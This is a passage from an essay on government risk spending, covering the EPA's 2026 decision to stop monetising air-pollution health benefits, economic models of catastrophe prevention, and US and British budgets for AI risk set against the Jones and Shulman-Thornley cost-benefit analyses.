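In January 2026 the EPA moved in the opposite direction and stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It made the change in its analysis of a rule on power plant turbines, saying that its estimates of these benefits had given the public false confidence. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the agency will still estimate how much pollution a rule prevents, but not what the avoided illness and deaths are worth, while it looks for better methods. According to an internal email quoted in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the change applies to every proposal from the agency's air office.

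The EPA denies that it will ignore deaths. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency can consider health effects without putting a money value on them. Some of the agency's concerns are reasonable. Business groups had long complained that the EPA justified limits on other pollutants, such as mercury, mostly by the fine particles that the same equipment also removed, a point that Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer and former head of the EPA's air office, makes in Bracewell (2026). If particles are the real problem, limiting them directly may be cheaper.

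But uncertainty is a poor reason to assign no value at all. Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and the EPA's best estimate is that it prevents 100 deaths. At the agency's VSL of $10.7 million, the benefit is $1.07 billion. Even if the rule prevented only a fifth as many deaths, the benefit would be $214 million, still more than the cost. The same rule looks like a loss if the analysis reports the $200 million cost beside tonnes of pollution with no dollar value. The EPA could have published a range or a break-even figure, which here is 19 deaths. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* also criticises the agency for attacking peer-reviewed methods that it had used for decades.

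Courts may not force the EPA to change its approach. Holmstead told NPR that the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that the law does not enforce any particular method (Bracewell (2026)). The EPA now sets some limits without considering costs, because Congress told it to, and writes other rules without putting a dollar value on their main benefit, because its own leaders chose to. The first practice tends to produce too much protection and the second too little, and neither depends on public opinion about air pollution.

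### Budgets that nobody compares

Even if each law and agency works well by itself, spending to reduce equal risks might still differ widely from one hazard to another. Cockpit doors and air marshals protect the same passengers, but no official had to choose between them. The aviation regulator ordered the doors and airlines paid for them, while the Department of Homeland Security runs and funds the marshals.

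Congress divides its annual spending among 12 subcommittees in each chamber. One handles the military, another homeland security, another health and another NASA. Each gets a total to spend, and money that a subcommittee saves normally stays with it. A member who wants to move $500 million from air marshals to outbreak monitoring has to take it from one subcommittee and give it to another, over the objections of the first one's members. The costs of regulations never pass through these subcommittees.

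Stephen Breyer described the effects on regulation in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), when he was a federal appeals judge. He had heard a case about a ten-year dispute over a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. Most of the site was already clean, and one company was contesting the last $9.3 million of work. That work would have raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245, although no children ate soil there because the site was a swamp.

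Breyer called it "tunnel vision" when an agency pursues its goal until the last bit of safety costs far more than it is worth. He also thought that agencies chose which hazards to tackle almost at random, often after a scare, and that they valued lives inconsistently. He blamed these problems on a cycle in which the public takes alarm, Congress passes strict and detailed laws, and regulators handle scientific uncertainty with cautious assumptions that add to the alarm.

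Breyer proposed a small group of elite civil servants with experience in several agencies and in Congress. They would have the authority to compare risks across the whole government and move resources towards the larger ones, and some protection from political pressure, as the base closure commission had. The main objection is that people who already distrust officials would have no way to remove the group, and the 2023 letter about public health officials suggests how strong that distrust can be. Kahan and colleagues would add that choosing between risks is partly a choice between values, which Breyer's experts would have no special right to make.

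The White House office that reviews regulations does part of this job, since its staff see rules from many agencies. But it reviews rules one at a time and cannot take money from a weapons programme to pay for vaccines. Breyer's plan concerned health regulation, so even if Congress had adopted it, nobody would have had the job of comparing spending on submarines with spending on disease laboratories.

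Breyer joined the Supreme Court in 1994 and agreed with the result in *Whitman*. He wrote separately that the law does not require the EPA to remove every risk at any cost, because a standard can protect public health without reducing the risk to zero.

### Too much or too little

These causes push spending in different directions, sometimes for the same hazard.

| Cause | Too much spending on | Too little spending on |
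|---|---|---|
| Votes | Payments to victims after a disaster | Preparedness that voters cannot see |
| Attention after a disaster | The latest threat, for a few years | The same threat once the emergency money runs out |
| Organised interests | Protection that companies sell or that supports local jobs | Protection that industries have to pay for |
| Blame | Preventing a repeat of a famous failure | Scattered deaths and shared responsibilities |
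| Laws that ignore costs | The last small part of a regulated risk | No clear prediction |
| Unpriced benefits | No clear prediction | Air pollution control |
| Separate budgets | Whatever already has money | Whatever has no agency of its own |

Nearly every cause raises spending on aviation security, and the air marshals' high cost per life saved fits that prediction. Most causes lower spending on pandemic prevention, except for a few years after an outbreak. Spending on air pollution is harder to predict, because the law strongly protects the public but the industries that pay for clean air are well organised. Contractors, local jobs and a visible enemy all favour defence spending, which is a reason to suspect that it is too high. But a country with all three could still need every submarine it buys, so testing that suspicion means looking at what the submarines do.

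## Why governments may underspend on catastrophes without misjudging them

Even if voters judged every risk correctly and no lobby or law distorted the budget, a government might spend less on preventing catastrophes than the lives at stake seem to justify. Economists attribute this to the incentives of separate countries and to the arithmetic of very large losses. Some of their arguments imply that governments should spend more, and others that low spending is correct.

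### Benefits that cross borders

A programme that stops a pandemic protects people in every country, including those that paid nothing. Suppose it costs $1 million per life saved worldwide, far less than the $14.1 million the US health department uses as the value of a statistical life. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so if the threat falls evenly, about one in 25 of the lives saved is American. A US government that counts only its own citizens would be paying $25 million per American life, so it would reject the programme. It would reject any such programme that cost more than about $560,000 per life worldwide. Britain, with less than 1% of the world's people, would pay more than $100 million per British life.

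If all countries shared the bill in proportion to population, each would pay $1 million for each of its own citizens saved, and most rich countries would gain. But each would gain even more if only the others paid, which economists call free riding. Within a country, the government prevents free riding by taxing everyone, as Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* explains, but there is no world government to tax countries.

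Free riding does the most harm to goods that depend on everyone's total effort, such as cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, contrasted these "summation" goods with "best-shot" goods, which one party can provide alone. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, gives asteroid defence as an example of the second kind, because one successful interception protects everybody. If astronomers learned that an asteroid would wipe out humanity in 25 years, a single country would have reason to pay for the whole mission. At the official American value of a life, 340 million lives are worth about $4,800 trillion, so the United States would gain by paying any amount it could afford.

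Other goods need every country to take part. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease might still exist if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons depends on restraint, which AI Impacts (2016) notes is difficult because many countries have strong reasons to want a nuclear deterrent. Rivals racing to build a dangerous technology have a similar problem, because a competitor that holds back is still exposed to a disaster that another one causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, however patient the competitors are, a higher shared risk does not stop a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks).

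Asteroid surveys test how far national self-interest explains spending on dangers that may never occur. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find most of the smaller asteroids, but a report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) found that the White House had not requested, and Congress had not provided, new money to do it. National self-interest predicts this, since most of the people protected would be foreigners. But Congress is now paying for the NEO Surveyor telescope, which national self-interest does not predict.

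### When fear of disaster makes countries cooperate

The prospect of a catastrophe can solve the free-rider problem. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) illustrates this with an experiment in which groups of six students played a game about climate change. Each student had €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90% chance of losing everything.

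If each of the six players gives €20, each keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps €4 on average. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, and Barrett thinks the others failed mainly because the players could not talk to each other. Countries can talk, and they can write a treaty under which each pays €20. If one country dropped out, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them and leave the last €36 to the dropout. The dropout would have about €4 whether it paid or risked the disaster, so it does better to stay in the treaty and keep €20.

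This works because everyone knows the target. Suppose instead that the target is equally likely to be any amount up to €120, and that the other five players have given €20 each. A sixth player who also gives €20 is certain to keep €20. One who gives nothing has a 15% chance of losing everything, but keeps €34 on average. If all six reason this way, each gives less than €4 and ends up with about €10 on average, half of what each would keep if all gave €20.

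Barrett found the same pattern in a more general model. Countries can agree to avoid a very costly catastrophe when they know where the threshold is, even if they don't know how bad the catastrophe would be. When the threshold is uncertain, cooperation normally collapses. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) later described circumstances in which rational players guarantee a disaster that all of them would rather avoid. Pandemics resemble the uncertain case, since nobody knows how much disease monitoring is enough, and each country's contribution lowers the risk a little for everyone.

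### Several catastrophes at once

A single world government would have no one to free ride on. But *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that such a government might still be right not to prevent some catastrophes, even if preventing each one, considered alone, would be worth the cost.

In their simplest example, people consume 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit in the future without catastrophes. Two catastrophes are coming, and each would halve future consumption, so both would leave a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer.

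| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

For example, a society might face two catastrophes, each of which would cost 35% of consumption to prevent. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either one, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. After paying for one, however, they would give up at most 33% of what remains to prevent the other, which is less than it costs. The best policy is to prevent one and live with the other.

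Martin and Pindyck then derive a rule for catastrophes that strike at random and can happen more than once. Let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up to remove a catastrophe, and τ the share that removing it costs. With the same welfare formula, the benefit B and cost K of each project are:

B = 1 ÷ (1 − w) − 1

K = 1 ÷ (1 − τ) − 1

The government should choose the set of projects with the highest score:

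Score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Benefits add while costs multiply, so each further project has to be better than the last to be worth doing. Suppose that preventing a large catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, so the benefit B is 1 and the cost K is 0.5. Preventing either of two smaller catastrophes is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each.

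| Catastrophes prevented | 1 + sum of benefits | Product of costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The large one | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |
| The two smaller ones | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |

An official who started with the best single project would prevent the large catastrophe and miss the best combination, so the government has to compare every possible set. Under the rule, if the government is already preventing one catastrophe, a second is worth preventing only if its B ÷ K is greater than 1 plus the B of the first.

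Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to rough estimates for seven threats: a deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Which threats a government should prevent depends on risk aversion, which measures how steeply welfare falls as people get poorer. At a value of 2, which gives the formula above, it should prevent everything except earthquakes and climate catastrophe. At a value of 4, it should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. It should prevent the virus in both cases, since that costs an estimated 2% of consumption and is worth 16% in the first case and 31% in the second.

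In these estimates, a government that follows the rule can refuse projects worth up to about 1.5 times their cost, or almost five times with the higher risk aversion. But this applies only if the government already spends several percent of national consumption on preventing other catastrophes. The only American spending on that scale is defence. If defence takes 3.2% of consumption and risk aversion is 2, each remaining dollar is worth about 7% more to the people who give it up. A 7% increase can't justify refusing a measure worth twice its cost.

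The model can also justify spending more. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 33% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat, and 40% if they also faced the other and nobody was going to prevent it. A country that neglects most threats should therefore be willing to pay more to prevent any one of them. The ordinary cost-benefit rule works well for a few small projects, but not for a long list of them. If preventing each of many small catastrophes costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, a government with a risk aversion of 2 should prevent only 17 of them.

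### Impatience in the face of extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the danger of extinction can itself weaken the incentive to prevent it, because people value the future less if they might not live to see it. Someone who cares only about themselves discounts the future for every risk of death, whether it threatens them alone or everybody.

People who care about their descendants discount the future less, because their children can enjoy what they leave behind. If births replace deaths, so that the population stays constant, a government that cares equally about every generation has no need to discount for individual deaths. It does discount for extinction, which leaves no descendants. If M is the yearly chance of extinction, the government multiplies the value of each successive year by a further 1 − M.

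The paradox arises when people learn that M is higher than they thought. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 95% of its value, but at 1% it keeps about 60%. People then invest less in the future, including in projects that would reduce the risk, which makes extinction more likely.

This reasoning is sound for a pension fund or a museum, which do nothing to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner accept that the result fails if people believe that a measure will lower the risk. The size of the error depends on what the measure does. Suppose people also discount the future at 3% a year for other reasons. The future is then worth about 32 years of present welfare if the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, and 25 years if it is 1%. A measure that removes a tenth of this year's risk lowers it by 0.01 percentage points in the safer world and by 0.1 points in the more dangerous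 one. In the more dangerous world, the reduction is ten times as large and the future it protects is worth about a fifth less, so the measure is nearly eight times as valuable.

The paradox holds only if a larger risk is no easier to reduce, so that a measure removes the same number of percentage points however large the risk is. In that case, the measure is worth about a fifth less in the more dangerous world. Its value falls much more for someone who discounts the future only for the chance of extinction, because the expected future shrinks from 1,000 years to 100. So people who care most about distant generations have the strongest reason to worry about the paradox.

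Impatience is also a poor explanation for what governments do now. Growiec and Prettner themselves describe politicians as acting as if the extinction risk were about zero, and if politicians believe that, the risk cannot be what makes them impatient.

### Measures that nobody can prove

Growiec and Prettner also describe a simpler cause of neglect, in which people dismiss a risk as speculative because it has never materialised. Officials can dismiss protective measures for the same reason. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a programme cuts this to 0.5%. The chance of a century without a disaster is 37% without the programme and 61% with it, so an auditor could learn very little from a disaster-free century about whether the programme worked. Ruling out the original 1% risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a disaster.

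A government that funds only proven measures will therefore never fund this one. The policy is reasonable, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe and sell protection against it. But it treats an unknown effect as zero, and governments apply it inconsistently. The United States buys submarines, for example, though no one can prove that another one makes nuclear war less likely. A demand for proof therefore explains low spending only where something else, such as a weak lobby, explains why a programme has to meet that demand.

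Officials can often test parts of a measure even if they can't test the whole. For example, exercises and past outbreaks might show that a monitoring network detects half of dangerous outbreaks early, and that health workers contain a third of those. The network would then help stop about one dangerous outbreak in six. Either fraction may be wrong, but officials can improve both with evidence, and the resulting estimate is better than assuming the network stops none.

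### When the worst case dominates

The economist Martin Weitzman thought it was a serious mistake to treat small, uncertain probabilities as zero. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argues that the worst outcomes can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in a disaster's severity makes it a hundred times less likely. Each increase then adds a tenth as much expected harm as the one before, and the total is finite. If each increase makes a disaster only five times less likely, it adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, and the total grows without limit. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. Weitzman argues that unprecedented threats are likely to have fat tails, because past data show how often ordinary events happen but provide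 little information about extremes.

The death toll of a real disaster cannot exceed the world's population. The unlimited loss in Weitzman's result, the dismal theorem, comes from assuming that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He recognised that nobody would pay an infinite amount, so he capped the loss. In one example, ordinary life has a welfare of −1, and the end of life on Earth, which has a 0.5% chance of happening, has a welfare of −1,000. Expected welfare is about −6, so with the welfare formula above, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk.

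Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that Weitzman's assumption about welfare has implausible implications. Under it, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in a hundred billion billion. Nordhaus thinks people tolerate a tiny chance of extinction when removing it would be ruinously expensive.

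Nordhaus also checked whether real tails are fat enough for the theorem to apply. Using declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated that the theorem would require a risk aversion of about 4 or more, which he considers higher than people normally have. This evidence is weaker than it looks because economists commonly use values from 2 to 5, according to Martin and Pindyck, and Nordhaus's own estimate for the deepest declines would lower the requirement to about 3.4. His data also cannot include a disaster that ended civilisation.

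Weitzman had already replied to an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He argued that removing the infinity does not remove the problem, because the answer then depends on the number that replaces it. In his example, if the end of life on Earth has a welfare of −100 instead of −1,000, people would give up 33% of their consumption, and at −10,000, they would give up 98%. Officials cannot learn the right number from surveys or markets. Weitzman wants economists to admit this to politicians and to show results for many assumptions.

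Nordhaus's best point is that even an enormous threat may not justify any spending if no measure can prevent the worst outcomes. Weitzman's fat-tail argument is about the size of the loss, but what a government should spend also depends on how much of the risk a measure removes. Knowing that the tail is fat doesn't show whether a treaty or a new technology would lower the risk. Weitzman himself asks how to compare the bad tail of climate change with the tails of proposed solutions such as nuclear power. Taken too literally, his argument could give a government an unlimited reason both to adopt a technology and to ban it.

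Barrett also points out that if the expected loss is unlimited, so is 4% of it, and every country should therefore pay to reduce the risk whether or not others do. Countries don't act this way. They may be making a mistake, or they may reject the assumption behind the theorem. Barrett cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that, for an individual, this assumption would make the value of a statistical life infinite, which everyday behaviour contradicts.

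Governments can take the worst cases into account without letting them decide everything. The judge Richard Posner argued, in a book reviewed in *The Big One* (Parson 2007), that asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism all deserve more attention than they get, and that economists could usefully assess them with ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### How much underspending the arguments could explain

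One way to compare the arguments is by how far a measure's benefits could exceed its cost with each argument still explaining why a government refused it. Refusing a measure worth twice its cost is easier to explain than refusing one worth a hundred times its cost.

| Argument | Benefit, as a multiple of cost, that a government might refuse | Should it spend more? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only citizens | Up to 25 for the United States and over 100 for Britain, if the threat falls evenly | Yes, if foreign lives count or countries can share the cost |
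| Waiting for others to pay | No fixed limit | Yes, through agreements |
| Several catastrophes at once | Up to about 1.5, or 5 with high risk aversion, and only after very large spending | No |
| Impatience from extinction risk | Up to about 1.3 with other discounting at 3%, or 10 with none | Yes, if a larger risk is also easier to reduce |
| No proof that a measure works | No fixed limit | Yes, if reasonable estimates show that it would pay |
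| Worst cases | None, since this argument favours spending | Yes, but nobody can calculate how much |

American pandemic preparedness shows how these limits apply. Health agencies want an extra $11.2 billion a year. If that money reduced the average toll of 14,000 American pandemic deaths a year by a fifth, it would save 2,800 lives a year, worth about $39 billion, or 3.5 times the cost. Counting only citizens cannot explain a refusal to spend it, because all of these lives are American. Martin and Pindyck's rule cannot explain it either, because the United States spends far too little on preventing other catastrophes for the rule to matter, and the effect of impatience is too weak. Waiting for others could explain part of it, if Congress expects foreign laboratories to develop the vaccines.

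Most of the refusal must then come from doubt that the money would work, or from the political and psychological causes that affect any budget. Doubt would be a good reason to refuse if the reduction were likely to be well under the 6% needed to break even. Free riding is a much better explanation for low spending on other countries' outbreaks, where few of the lives saved in a typical year are American.

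## What governments spend on AI risk and what cost-benefit analysis supports

AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm, either because people misuse it or because it escapes human control. Governments began to budget for this risk only in the 2020s, and the amounts are tiny compared with what they spend on the older threats.

### American and British budgets

The main American body is a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It tests powerful AI models, for example to see whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The Biden administration called the centre the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super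 Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's current budget at $11 million and the White House's request for 2027 at $28 million. The same request would cut the budget for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for a federal AI security centre (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Congress would still have to provide the money in its yearly budget bills. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the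 centre needed.

The Senate has not settled the centre's funding either. Its Appropriations Committee drafted a bill in November, and the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, with no separate figure for the centre. The stopgap law that runs until 11 December covers NIST as well as the Pentagon, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as unsettled.

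Britain is spending more. In October 2026 its government announced an extra £120 million, about $160 million, for the AI Security Institute, which also tests models (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the money lasts four years, that is about 58 cents per person a year, compared with about 3 cents per person in the American centre's 2026 budget.

The government also promised £165 million for protection against biological threats. Of this, £100 million will go to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccine development. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million more, mostly as free use of their models and computers (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)).

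The European Union relies more on regulation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce those models' risks at their own expense, so a large part of the cost does not appear in a public budget.

### What counts as spending on AI risk

Official descriptions make it hard to tell how much of these budgets counts as spending on AI risk. NIST says the $28 million would pay for safety tests, but also speed up American innovation and help American AI companies win foreign customers. The British laboratory would be useful against a natural outbreak even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) itemises the British package, and about a third of it goes to things like a chip design academy, a prize for AI in public services and investments in robotics companies.

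| Spending | Amount | Is it spending on AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| American centre, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Mostly |
| NIST's other AI research, 2026 | At least $55 million | Partly |
| Extra money for Britain's AI Security Institute | £120 million | Yes |
| British biosecurity initiative | £165 million | Partly |
| British cyber defence projects | £130 million | Partly |
| AI in American government-backed science | $5 billion | No |
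| American federal AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Very little |

The $55 million comes from Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Kovac (2026) reported the $5 billion pledge in July in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

The contracts mostly buy AI for the armed forces. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts over two and a half years that mention AI in their descriptions. These are worth $7.2 billion in committed money and up to $91.8 billion if agencies use every option. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the larger figure. The committed money alone comes to about $2.9 billion a year, nearly 300 times the centre's 2026 budget. Some of it may make military AI more reliable,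 but most buys new abilities, a few of which could add to the risk.

Company spending on safety is harder to count, because the work that stops a model from giving dangerous answers also makes it easier to sell. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to Reuters. If 1% of that went to research on catastrophic risks, the company spent more than $120 million on it, over twelve times what Congress gave the centre. Public budgets therefore understate society's spending on AI risk by an unknown amount.

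### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to slow a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. If AI is at least as likely to kill each American over the next decade, spending on a similar scale might be sensible. Jones accepts that the response to Covid-19 may have been too large or too small, and he uses it only as a starting point.

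In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. Spending more means consuming less now but having a better chance of being alive later. The best choice is where one more dollar of either does equal good, which gives this rule:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and Jones picks a cautious value for each of the three factors.

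- **Effectiveness** is 0.01, meaning that if everyone spends 1% more, the risk falls by 0.01% of its size.
- **Risk** is the chance that AI kills everyone, which he puts at 1%.
- **Value of life** is 180, because a VSL of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of national output could be right. For the United States that is about $520 billion a year.

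In the full model, effectiveness is no longer fixed, and each further dollar reduces risk slightly less than the one before. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

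| Change to the baseline | Recommended share of output each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, such as a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small, money did little to reduce it, or both. In the baseline case, optimal spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

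### Counting all ten years of the cost

The 15.8% figure is inconsistent with the model's own inputs. Output per person is about $85,000 a year, so spending 15.8% of it would cost each American about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. Each person's risk of death would fall by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 if a statistical life is valued at $10 million. The programme would therefore cost about four times its benefit and fail a cost-benefit test.

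The March 2025 version of the model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up. Counting all ten years in both calculations reverses the baseline result. Spending a year's output would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, a benefit worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would bring only about 40 cents of benefit, so optimal spending would be zero. With the same correction, it would also be zero in about four-fifths of the random runs.

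The shorter calculation holds up better. If raising spending by 1% lowers a 1% risk by 0.01% of its size, each person's chance of dying falls by 1 in a million, which is worth $10. Spending is therefore worth raising until another 1% costs $10 per person, which happens at $1,000 per person. This is 1.8% of one year's consumption, but it has to cover the whole decade. For 340 million Americans, that is $34 billion a year, about a fifteenth of Jones's stated figure but still more than a thousand times the White House's request for the centre.

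The two versions disagree because they make different assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. In the full model, $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 8 million and saves an expected 41 American lives, at roughly $25 million each. The first billion is only about 1.4 times as useful in this model as the average billion would be if a whole year's output were spent. That is a strange assumption, because the American government has spent very little on AI risk and the best projects usually come first. The first few billion dollars would be worth spending if they worked two and a half times as well as the model assumes.

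### Shulman and Thornley's programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether specific measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They want to show that governments should do more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations are given no weight.

The calculation starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is the same in each decade, this is 1.85% per decade.

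Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so if Americans face the same danger as everyone else, at least five-ninths of them would die in a global catastrophe before then.

1.85% × 5/9 = 1.03%

An American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, after allowing for people who will die of something else first. That is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for more than half of the catastrophe risk.

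Their programme would cost $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion.

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence, at the level the Biden administration proposed in 2022 | $176.4 billion |
| A network that checks rivers and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| Stronger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off high alert | Up to $10 billion |
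| Research on AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

They judge that the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To defend this, they ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that are, as far as we can tell, like ours, and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The reduction would save an expected 181,500 American lives. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest official transport figure, and discount for ten years at 7%, the highest official rate.

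181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. With the inputs they find more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), it is more than 20 times the cost.

The result is much weaker evidence for spending on AI than for spending on disease. Nearly 94% of the money would go to biological defence, and Shulman and Thornley argue that those measures would pay for themselves by preventing pandemics as bad as Covid-19. Only 3% would go to measures against AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the concern. The estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is for the whole programme, which could therefore still pass a cost-benefit test if the AI research achieved nothing.

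The AI research is easy to test separately. If the government spends $10 billion now and the benefit comes in ten years, then at a 3% discount rate and the health department's value of $14.1 million per life, the research has to save about 950 American lives in expectation to break even. For a catastrophe that would kill five-ninths of Americans, that means lowering the probability by 5 in a million, or one part in 2,000 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade. The research probably does at least that well, but this is weak evidence that $10 billion is the right amount, because spending $100 billion to remove one part in 200 would pass the same test.

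| Basis for the amount | American spending on AI risk per year |
|---|---|
| White House request for the centre, 2027 | $28 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's AI research | Up to $1 billion |
| Jones's short calculation, counting ten years of cost | $34 billion |
| Jones's short calculation, as stated | $520 billion |
| Jones's baseline model, as stated | $4.6 trillion |
| Jones's baseline model, counting ten years of cost | Nothing |

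### How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates of the danger come from surveys and forecasting tournaments, because no such catastrophe has happened. In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question described the outcome. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording moved researchers' answers implausibly far.

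In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee quotes medians of 12% for AI experts, 6% for experts in other fields and 2.1% for superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on other questions. A survey of the public gave 5%.

Nobody can yet say whether the AI experts or the superforecasters are right. The experts know more about the technology, but people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study it. The superforecasters' record comes from questions that had answers within a few years, so it may not carry over to forecasts about the rest of the century.

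The superforecasters' 2.1% estimate implies about a 0.28% chance of catastrophe in any one decade, and a catastrophe would kill at least 34 million Americans. On those figures, the $10 billion research programme would break even if it removed about 1% of the risk. People who trust either the superforecasters or the AI experts can therefore support it, provided they think research can reduce the risk by at least that much.

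The argument is weaker on the death toll. Ord's 10% estimate and the researchers' survey both include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10% as catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. If half of that probability came from futures in which people survived, the expected deaths from AI would be half as large. Permanently losing control would also be terrible, but the VSL does not measure that harm.

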